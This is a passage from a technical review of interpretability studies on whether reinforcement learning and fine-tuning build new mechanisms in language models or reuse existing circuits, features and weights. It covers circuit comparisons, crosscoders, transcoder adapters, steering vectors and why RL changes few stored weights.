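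The corrupted prompts cause a bigger problem. In both examples that Wang and colleagues publish, only the last number changes, so that (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88. The model processes each prompt from left to right, so its activations are identical in the two runs until it reaches that number. Any connection that computes 43 − 7 before then scores zero. A connection that later carries only the result, 36, to the multiplication also scores zero, because the result is 36 in both runs.

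That is the connection from f to g, the one we most want to find. If the other prompts follow the same pattern, the two-step circuit consists mostly of connections that handle the second number, and its overlap with the union may come mainly from multiplication and division.

We don't know what the 31 unshared connections in the top 100 do. They might pass on the first result, but the choice of prompts makes this unlikely. They might handle brackets, or have scores so close to the threshold that a different set of prompts would have excluded them. Among the top 1,000, more than half are unshared. Changing the 7 to a 9 in the corrupted prompt, while leaving the 21 alone, would show which connections carry the first result. Ablating the unshared connections would then show whether two-step problems depend on them and single steps don't. Sheng and Fu tested the extra components in their logic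 models this way.

Wang and colleagues also tested the union by using it to decide which layers should get more trainable parameters. Accuracy on two-step problems was 65.5% with the union's layers, 67.2% with layers chosen from the two-step circuit itself, and 62.3% with random layers. The union therefore helps somewhat in finding where training on the composed task needs capacity, but a layer is a much larger unit than a connection.

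### Joining circuits for string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, joined circuits and ran the combined circuits. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations and combinations of them. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of activations that could reproduce the model's output when every other activation was replaced with its average.

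Given the string A B C, the operation "repeat" produces A B C A B C, "reverse" produces C B A, and "echo" produces A B C C. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union of the circuits for "reverse" and "swap", which exchanges the first and last letters, reached 33% accuracy on "shift", which moves the first letter to the end.

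This isn't composition in the sense of g(f(x)), because reversing a repeated string gives C B A C B A, not A B C C. Mondorf and colleagues tested the unions only on other single operations, not on one applied to the result of another. The whole model could already perform echo 99.9% of the time. Joining two circuits keeps more of the model than either circuit does, so it may have restored an ability that the ablation had removed. Adding the same number of unrelated activations to one circuit would help test this. The model had also trained on combinations from the start, so the experiment can't show what such training adds.

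Their results show that two circuits can share most of their parts and still do different things. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap more than most, with about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair also belonging to the larger one, yet none of the three scored above 27% on another's operation. When they searched for circuits by replacing activations with zero instead of their average, they found notably different circuits, an early sign that a model may not have one unique circuit for each task.

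### When a stronger head looks new

All these methods require a cutoff for how important a component must be to count as part of a circuit, so a small change in importance can make a component look like a new part. In this invented example, training changes the importance of three of five heads, and researchers define the circuit either as every head with importance above 0.10 or as the three most important heads.

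| Head | Before | After | Every head above 0.10 | Three most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | kept | kept |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 | kept | removed |
| C | 0.09 | 0.14 | new | new |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | kept | kept |
| E | 0.00 | 0.13 | new | never included |

Both rules count head D as unchanged, although it changed most, and head C as new, although it became only slightly stronger. With a fixed number of places, the circuit loses head B, which did not change, and leaves out head E, the only head that started from nothing.

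This matters for the "emergent heads" in *Thinking Sparks!*. The paper calls a head emergent if it is in the circuit of a model trained for reasoning but not in its base model's circuit. Each circuit started from the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, with a further cut-off of 0.1. SFT added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed. RL added few at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

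The two circuits also came from different text. Each model's normal prompt contained an answer in its own style, and its corrupted prompt contained an answer in the other model's style. For example, a base-model answer might start by turning to Python, while a reasoning-model answer might start with "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that responds to an informal opening could therefore look emergent even if training hadn't changed it.

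Another experiment in the same paper suggests that some emergent heads were already active before training. The researchers halved the base model's output from heads that had emerged after 100 steps of RL on school maths problems. The base model's accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition, fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its accuracy on an easier set of maths problems rose from 56% to 63%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop is three problems. But if these heads had done nothing before training, halving their output would not have changed either score.

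The paper also tested whether trained models need their emergent heads, with mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model (one trained on a stronger model's solutions), setting 5–10 of these heads to zero lowered the score on AMC, another competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Removing heads that belonged only to the base model's circuit lowered it further, to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the emergent heads raised the scores on three of four tests.

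In a separate model trained with SFT, removing about ten emergent heads often brought scores close to zero. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions had the same effect on the smaller distilled model. The heads may therefore be essential for producing any sensible text, rather than performing a new kind of reasoning.

### How much of the old circuit survives RL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues compared SFT with RL in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained the fine-tuned model further with RL. In each model, they searched for a set of heads where patching in activations from an altered question, such as one with its answer options swapped, could change the answer.

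Among the models with the highest scores on the science questions, RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than SFT did. In the main comparison, the RL model kept about 68% of the base circuit's heads and the SFT model kept 52%. The RL model's output probabilities had still moved further from the base model's than the SFT model's had, so a larger change in a model's outputs does not necessarily mean a larger change in its circuit.

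These percentages should be compared with chance because the circuits are large. The base circuit included 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. The SFT model's circuit contained about 46% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the base circuit, only slightly less than the actual 52%. For the RL model, chance would give about 51%, compared with the actual 68%. About 5 of the 16 points between the two models therefore come from the size of their circuits. RL still preserved more of the base circuit, but the low figure for SFT could mean either that SFT reorganised the circuit or that the search is unreliable. Running the search twice on the unchanged base model would show how well two searches agree.

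The share of the base circuit that RL kept also rose during training, from 69.8% after the first pass through the data to 72.5% after the second. Some heads must have left the circuit and returned. This is easier to explain if they fell below a threshold than if training destroyed and rebuilt them.

If RL tends to preserve existing circuits, that could be one reason it taught composition better than fine-tuning did in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. But Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied one model, looked only at attention heads, and didn't test composition.

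### An RL gain that passes through existing heads

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of replacing single heads in the original model with their counterparts from an RL-trained model, instead of comparing lists of heads.

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which have two modes with the same weights. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers. In the other mode, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block, and the model answers directly. They applied RL only in the second mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode.

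RL could have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or it could have brought back its thinking mode. To measure the second effect, they had the original model process the same text in both modes and took the difference between its average activations, v. They then measured δ, the change that RL had made to the activations without thinking mode, and calculated

α = (δ · v) / (v · v).

An α of 0 means RL hasn't moved the activations towards thinking mode, and an α of 1 means RL has moved them by the full difference between the modes, although they may also have moved in other directions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, α reached 0.56.

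To find the heads that control the mode in the original model, the researchers blocked attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attend to it most. This raised α from 0 to 0.78, while blocking it in a random 5% of heads gave 0.03. A small number of heads therefore keep the model out of thinking mode by attending to the empty block.

They then ran the original model on a fixed text and replaced the output of one head at a time with that of the same head in the RL-trained model. Replacing the output of one head in layer 18 produced 44% of the shift that RL had caused. That head was also among the top 0.2% of heads for attention to the empty block. The researchers repeated this in models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend to the block most.

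As in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, a copied output also includes changes from earlier layers, so RL may not have altered this head's own weights. But the change passes through a head that already helped control the mode. This is much better evidence of reuse than overlap between two circuits, because it shows what the head did before training and that RL acts through it.

The test of single heads measured only activations. To test the effect on accuracy, Zhu and colleagues exchanged the two models' activations along the eight directions in each layer that best separate the two modes. Giving the RL-trained model the original's values removed 75% of its accuracy gain, and giving the original the RL-trained model's values produced half of that gain. Exchanging values along eight random directions had little effect.

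With the RL weight changes tripled, about half of the model's responses included the marker that closes a reasoning block, although none was open. Larger updates also improved accuracy, but never beyond that of the original model in thinking mode.

In the example of red and fox, this corresponds to switching on an existing connection. However, Qwen3's developers had already trained it to reason at length, so RL could bring back a complete and effective mode. Yuan and colleagues' models had no known mode that reliably chained the string functions, so learning to compose may require more than switching on an existing connection.

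## Are a reasoning model's internal features already in its base model?

Comparing circuits can miss a new function inside an existing component. A finer test is to compare features, the directions that represent particular properties. Training may have built something new if the reasoning model has features that its base model lacks, but if both have the same features, the improvement has to come from how the network uses them. Comparing two related models in this way is called model diffing.

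### One dictionary for two models

Features overlap, so researchers can't read them off single neurons. Instead, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Dictionaries trained separately on each model can't be compared directly, because entry 500 in one has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other.

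Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. For an input x, feature j has a single strength fⱼ(x) but two directions, bⱼ in the base model and tⱼ in the fine-tuned one. Leaving out a constant, the crosscoder approximates the two models' activations as

base: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) bⱼ, fine-tuned: Σⱼ fⱼ(x) tⱼ.

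Researchers then classify each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions. If bⱼ is near zero in length, the feature adds almost nothing to the base model's activations and counts as specific to the fine-tuned model. If the lengths are similar, the feature counts as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each model, and most of those were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way.

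### Why shared features can look new

The crosscoder's training penalises each feature by its strength times the sum of its two lengths, to keep the number of active features small. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can make a shared feature look new.

Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. For each model, the crosscoder reconstructs this contribution as the value s that minimises (true value − s)² + λs, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 1, s is the true value minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. So the crosscoder reconstructs 2.5 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model, and the feature looks new even though the base model has a weak version of it.

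The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two, one for each model. The penalty adds the two lengths separately, so it is the same whether or not the feature is split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one feature was classified as specific to the base model and the other as specific to the fine-tuned model, even though their directions were identical.

They developed a check for both problems. For each feature that looks new, they find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed tests based on this ratio.

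A version called BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. Most of the features it classified as chat-specific passed, and they also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 features from this crosscoder, added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of a response, this removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, while adding the less specific half removed 6%.

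Other corrections reserve parts of the dictionary for particular kinds of features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues required some features to have the same direction in both models and gave them a lower penalty. These features captured much of what the models share, and the remaining model-specific features became easier to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves a separate part of the dictionary for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves capacity for differences, and it found a relevant feature in all 10 narrowly fine-tuned models it tested, compared with 6 for the best earlier crosscoder.

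Crosscoders can also wrongly classify features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two models trained separately from scratch. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common.

Even a perfect classification wouldn't show whether training created a new mechanism or rerouted existing ones. Suppose training teaches a model to answer "fox" for red. On that question, the direction for fox is active in the trained model but not in the base model. A crosscoder gives each feature only one strength for both models, so the existing fox feature can't represent this difference. The crosscoder may add a second fox feature that is specific to the trained model, although the concept isn't new. It could do so whether training had written a new table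 or connected f to g. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that is now active in different contexts.

### Tool calls and the word "wait"

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had trained to call software tools. They used crosscoders that reserve some features for each model. On 40 prompts, strengthening one RL-specific feature in the RL-trained model raised the share of responses that named the right tool by 65 percentage points. Strengthening 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points, so features that both models have could produce nearly the same effect.

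They also replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions. The base model then named the right tool in 6.8% of responses, up from none, but it never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues infer that the choice of tool lies partly in shared features and the exact format in RL-specific ones. The evidence is weak, because reconstruction also raised the RL-trained model's score from 19% to 50%. A faithful copy of the activations wouldn't improve a model, so the crosscoder, which had trained on 40,000 examples of tool use, was probably steering both models.

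Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied reasoning models' habit of writing "wait" before they reconsider something. From a crosscoder with 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raise the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lower it. Both groups included many features shared with the base model, and the second group had more features specific to the reasoning model. But they used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and they warn readers not to rely too much on this distinction between shared and specific features. Their steering results don't depend on it. Strengthening one of the features made the model return to its initial approach, and strengthening another made it repeat that it didn't know.

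### A backtracking signal that the base model doesn't act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested reuse without a crosscoder. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning or a candidate answer to try another. Their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on written reasoning from a stronger model.

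Both models read the same text, written by the reasoning model. For each model, the researchers averaged the layer 10 activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked, and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the text. This gave one steering vector from each model, and they added each vector to the activations of both models.

| Vector taken from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
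|---|---|---|
| Base model | no backtracking | backtracking |
| Reasoning model | no backtracking | backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction, so they probably capture much the same thing. The base model's vector barely points towards the output vectors for the word "wait", so it doesn't work by directly favouring that word. The vector had a much larger effect than random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, although noise alone made the model write "wait" somewhat more often.

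So the base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but it doesn't backtrack in response. A model can therefore have a representation without using it in a particular way. In the red and fox example, this is like finding that f already produces the 3 but nothing uses it.

Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed the representation instead of building backtracking from scratch. Their result supports the claim about the representation but doesn't show where the rest of the circuit came from. Training might have connected the signal to an existing mechanism for reconsidering an answer, or built that mechanism too. Even the reasoning model's own vector didn't make the base model backtrack, so whatever turns the signal into backtracking was missing or inactive in the base model.

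We also don't know what the signal represents. It might be doubt about the current answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a direction for a model's stated confidence also controls whether it backtracks after proposing an answer, while a direction fitted to backtracking doesn't control stated confidence. That would make sense if low confidence is one of several causes of backtracking. Ward and colleagues, who studied only one pair of models, likewise suspect that their direction is one of several causes, because it is active in most of the text and doesn't predict backtracking well.

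### A base model that writes with help from a thinking model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and a reasoning model, which they call a thinking model. Their hybrid works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features sorts the thinking model's sentences into categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
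2. Each category gets a steering vector for the base model. The base model reads text written by the thinking model, and wherever the two would continue differently, training adjusts the vector to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token.
3. On a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

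A small additional network sets the strength of each vector. The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid − base) / (thinking − base).

For example, with the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) model, accuracy on MATH500 was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the hybrid and 95.8% for the thinking model, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap. A negative percentage for the gap recovered means the hybrid did worse than the base model.

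| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
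| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The average is 76% for the four RL-trained models and about 8% for the four distilled models. Including QwQ with the distilled models raises their average to 11%, the figure Venhoff and colleagues report. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves.

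### Does the hybrid separate when from how?

The base model's weights stay fixed, so the hybrid's gains on RL-trained pairs show that small interventions can make the base model reason much better. It is harder to establish whether the thinking model contributes only the timing.

One reason is that the steering vectors were trained on the thinking model's next tokens, so they can hold information about what to write. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied to only 5–12% of tokens in the RL-trained pairs, can't contain the answers. That seems right, since 15 vectors for a base model with 1.5 billion parameters hold about 23,000 numbers. But this could be enough to encode a general method, such as writing out each calculation before using its result, and knowing how to reason includes knowing such methods.

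The timing signal can also contain some of the skill. Suppose the base model is about to write 42 where the correct value is 36. The thinking model predicts 36, and because the two disagree, the hybrid adds a vector at that point. The base model receives only the vector, but the vector's timing depends on the thinking model having calculated the correct value. The hybrid also has to run the thinking model over the whole solution as it develops.

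Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the RL-trained pairs, where the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger. The vectors, categories and positions therefore all matter, but the controls don't measure how hard it is to choose the positions. A better test would have a simple classifier choose them from the base model's activations alone.

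Some of the gap may also reflect abilities that a few solved examples in the prompt would bring out. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that adding such examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 40% to 75%, almost the same as the 76% it reached after RL. On MATH500, examples raised it from 36% to only 45%, compared with 61% after RL. If the ORZ base models behave similarly, examples alone could bring out much of what the hybrid recovers on GSM8K. This would still favour reuse over new mechanisms, but it wouldn't require a sophisticated method for choosing when to use each reasoning step. On the two sets of harder problems, the hybrid recovered only about half of the gap for the two larger RL-trained models, and the rest could include new skills.

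The low figures for distilled models are ambiguous too. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors might simply be worse at capturing what distillation changes. For R1-Distill-8B, though, Ward and colleagues used the same two models and also found that steering couldn't make the base model behave like the reasoning model. Both results would make sense if distillation reused an old signal but added something new that responds to it.

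### Fitting the difference between MLP layers

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for that new part directly. A crosscoder compares what two models represent, whereas a transcoder adapter approximates the difference in what their MLP layers compute. For an input x,

MLP of the reasoning model (x) ≈ MLP of the base model (x) + T(x),

where T is the adapter. Each adapter feature looks for one pattern in the input and, if it finds that pattern, adds a fixed direction to the output. Hu and colleagues trained adapters with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled reasoning version. The combined model uses the reasoning model's attention, the base model's MLPs and the adapters.

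On average, only 0.1 to 10 features were active per layer and token, depending on the adapter. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39% of tokens. The combined model's differed on 14% with the sparsest adapter and 9% with the densest. The combined model also wrote responses about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the reasoning model's gain in accuracy. So the difference between the MLPs is much simpler to describe than the MLPs themselves.

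Hu and colleagues then used a language model to classify 7,000 of the features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content such as mathematics or code, and only 8.6% seemed directly related to reasoning. The researchers suggest that training may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. However, these percentages only count features, and a rare feature can have a large effect.

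Hu and colleagues, for example, identified 4,812 features that promote hesitation words such as "wait" and 811 that respond to formatting tokens at fixed places in the prompt. Together they make up 2.4% of the adapter. Removing both groups reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, which used AIME problems from 2025.

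They also added the features to a model with the reasoning model's attention but the base model's MLPs. Without them, this model almost never wrote "wait". The formatting group alone raised the frequency to 0.2 and the other group alone to 1.5, but together they raised it to 8.2, more than in the full combined model. The two groups therefore work as a small circuit, with one increasing the effect of the other.

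In one example, the model correctly concluded that a sum was 70 and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the causes of that word through the adapter. The features that promote "wait" depended on few other adapter features apart from the formatting group. Most of the remaining influence came from the text through the base model's computation, which fits Ward and colleagues' account of an existing signal put to a new use. The 70 had no meaningful influence, and no adapter feature seemed to be checking the answer. At least in this case, the apparent decision to double-check may have been little more than a learned tendency to write "wait".

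### What the adapters leave to attention

Hu and colleagues combined the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs, without an adapter, and the resulting model showed little sign of reasoning. Its top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adjusting its normalisation settings or adding examples to the prompt didn't help much. The combination should have worked if training had only changed where attention heads look, so this is good evidence that the change in the MLPs was necessary.

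The change in attention may still have been important. Every model with an adapter kept the reasoning model's attention, and Hu and colleagues didn't report results for the reverse combination, adapters with the base model's attention. They describe the changes to attention as unexplained. This is a large gap for our purposes, because attention is what carries a result from one position to another.

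An adapter feature also isn't necessarily a new mechanism. In the example of red and fox, training could connect the two skills by turning g's reading weights towards the direction in which f writes. The MLP that holds g would then start responding to f's 3, and an adapter would represent this change as a feature that detects f's 3 and writes "fox". The adapter would learn the same feature if training had instead left g alone and stored a separate entry for f's 3. Only the edit test on g would distinguish these cases.

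### Following RL with a fixed dictionary

The adapter results are for a distilled model, whereas Du and colleagues studied RL. They collected activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from checkpoints saved during 600 steps of RL on maths problems. They then trained one sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on all of these activations and kept it fixed. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and its change during RL is its average strength at the end minus that at the start.

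Most features barely changed. The largest changes were in about ten features, and they were nearly five times as large in layer 27, near the output, as in layer 6. The features that became stronger respond mainly to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those that became weaker respond to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

Du and colleagues next added the strengthened features to layer 27 of the base model without changing the model's weights. They scored answers in two ways because the training reward had required both the right number and a particular format.

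| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of RL, but most of that effect was learning to present an answer in the right format. The model's accuracy as measured by the reward more than tripled, while its ability to reach the right number hardly changed. Other studies that infer new skills from rewarded accuracy need to rule out that the gains come from formatting.

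Longer training did improve the arithmetic. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy counting answers in any format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in the same test. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features the model needs for calculation. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. But putting the calculation features into the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points gained through RL.

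These calculation features gradually weaken as the base model writes a solution, but they stay active in the RL-trained model. Du and colleagues think the model has to keep the calculation going from step to step, which a constant push can't imitate. RL may have taught existing components to keep supplying the same features, which would be rerouting, or it may have created a new mechanism that maintains them. Tracking the features' strength doesn't show which.

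The dictionary could also have missed new features, since it left about half of the variation in activations unexplained. The measurements of change came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Measuring there may work well for detecting how a model is about to format its answer, but it is poorly suited to detecting when the model uses one result to compute the next.

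### From reasoning habits to known skills

Backtracking, checking and setting subgoals are habits of reasoning, and none of these experiments trained a model to chain two skills it had been shown to have. Nobody can list the atomic skills that backtracking requires or confirm that the base model can perform each of them, so when steering fails to produce backtracking, we can't tell whether the model lacks a skill or a connection between skills. Higher scores on the maths tests are similarly ambiguous, since they could come from better arithmetic, formatting or use of intermediate results.

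Yuan and colleagues' string functions would avoid this, because their model knew every function before RL on pairs began. Researchers could fit an adapter to the models from before and after that training, using only pairs the model had practised, and then test it on pairs left out of RL. If RL taught a general way of moving from one function to the next, the adapter should help with these too, and the model should still be able to apply single functions when the adapter's features are removed. If the adapter helped only with practised pairs, RL would seem to have changed how the model handles those particular functions, as some of Kong and colleagues' results suggest. Researchers could then add the adapter to a model that kept its original attention, to measure how much of the improvement depends on the attention heads.

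## What does it show that reinforcement learning changes few weights?

Comparing two models' weights is much simpler than comparing their circuits or features, because you only have to check which numbers differ. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for ten models and seven training algorithms. RL had changed only about 5–30% of the weights, although it could have changed all of them. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 86% of the weights were the same after about 8,000 training steps. SFT changed 85–94% of the weights in the models they checked.

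Some of the seven algorithms learn from pairs of better and worse answers, which is not what "RL" has meant so far in this report. Training changed 14–32% of the weights in the models that learned from their own attempts.

The changed weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix in similar proportions, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changes also had almost full rank, so unlike a LoRA update, they couldn't be written as a combination of a few simple patterns.

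Separate runs tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 61% of the weights that one changed were also changed by the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59% as a share of one run's changed weights, compared with 23% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that full training had changed. The resulting models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones on a set of maths problems, 72.2% compared with 69.8%. Between 90% and 94% of their weights also matched those of the fully trained models. Most of this agreement was guaranteed, because the frozen weights had barely moved in the full run either. If about 80% of the weights were frozen, only 50–70% of the trained ones matched.

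The weights that RL changes don't look much like a small circuit for the task. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 20% is 1.6 billion weights, and they are spread evenly over every layer, while the circuits in earlier sections run through particular heads and layers. The small share of changed weights therefore isn't strong evidence that RL only adjusts a small circuit already in the starting model, which would count strongly against new mechanisms.

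### How rounding hides small changes

Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that divides the range between each power of two and the next into 128 equal steps. Larger numbers therefore have larger gaps between them. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves this weight by less than half the gap, about 0.00006, the new value rounds back to 0.02.

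A single RL step often moves a weight by only about 0.000001. The table shows how many such steps in the same direction it takes to change the stored value.

| Weight | Gap between stored values | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | about 1,000 |

The small steps can add up because training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and rounds it whenever the model runs. If training uses bfloat16 throughout, rounding erases them.

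Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, traced the sparsity to this rounding. They trained five models with up to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves a weight. But about 99% of the weights had the same value after rounding as before the step, because most of the updates were too small to change the rounded value.

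They attribute this to RL's low learning rate, which scales each step. They used a rate of 0.000003, and rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. At the rate they used, a typical step is too small to change about 95–98% of the weights in these models. The steps accumulate over a whole run, which is why Mukherjee and colleagues found that far more than 1% of the weights had changed.

The share of weights that change also depends on how researchers count. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that rule, a weight of 0.001 can move to the next value the number format can store and still count as unchanged. With a much stricter threshold, the share of changed weights in one of their models rises from 19% to 48%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted any change in the stored value and found that RL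 had changed 8–64% of the weights, depending on the model.

The sparsity is real even if rounding causes it. If a model runs in bfloat16, only changes to the stored values can affect its behaviour, so the changed weights account for everything it learned. But a model doesn't need sparse changes to learn the same thing. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

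### Why some weights change more easily

Zhu and colleagues call sparsity a surface artefact of how the pretrained weights determine where RL makes its changes. They describe three "gates" that an update passes through.

The first gate limits how much each step changes the model's outputs. Because RL trains on the model's own attempts, it doesn't pull the model towards unfamiliar text. Many RL algorithms also limit how far a single update can change the probability of a token. Suppose a small step of length Δ changes the output probabilities by about ½λΔ², where λ measures how sensitive the outputs are in that direction. If the change can't exceed K, then

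Δ ≤ √(2K/λ).

If the outputs are 100 times as sensitive in one direction as in another, a step in the first direction can be only a tenth as long.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights, which determines the sensitive directions. Measuring these directly takes too much computation for a large model, so Zhu and colleagues used the principal weights as a substitute. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, some much stronger than others, and the principal weights are the largest entries when the matrix is rebuilt from only its strongest patterns. RL changed fewer of the principal weights than chance would predict, and it left the strengths of the main patterns almost unchanged. SFT changed those strengths much more.

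The third gate is rounding, which hides small changes, particularly in large weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as this account predicts.

Rounding alone could explain why RL's visible changes favour small weights. Better evidence for the second gate comes from training different parts of the network. Zhu and colleagues found that the model learned poorly when they trained only the principal half of the weights, but almost as well as with full training when they trained only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total.

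They also compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. This confirms the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found, but Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the starting weights.

To test this, they rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model so that the model still computed the same outputs, then ran RL on it. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but remained high in the others.

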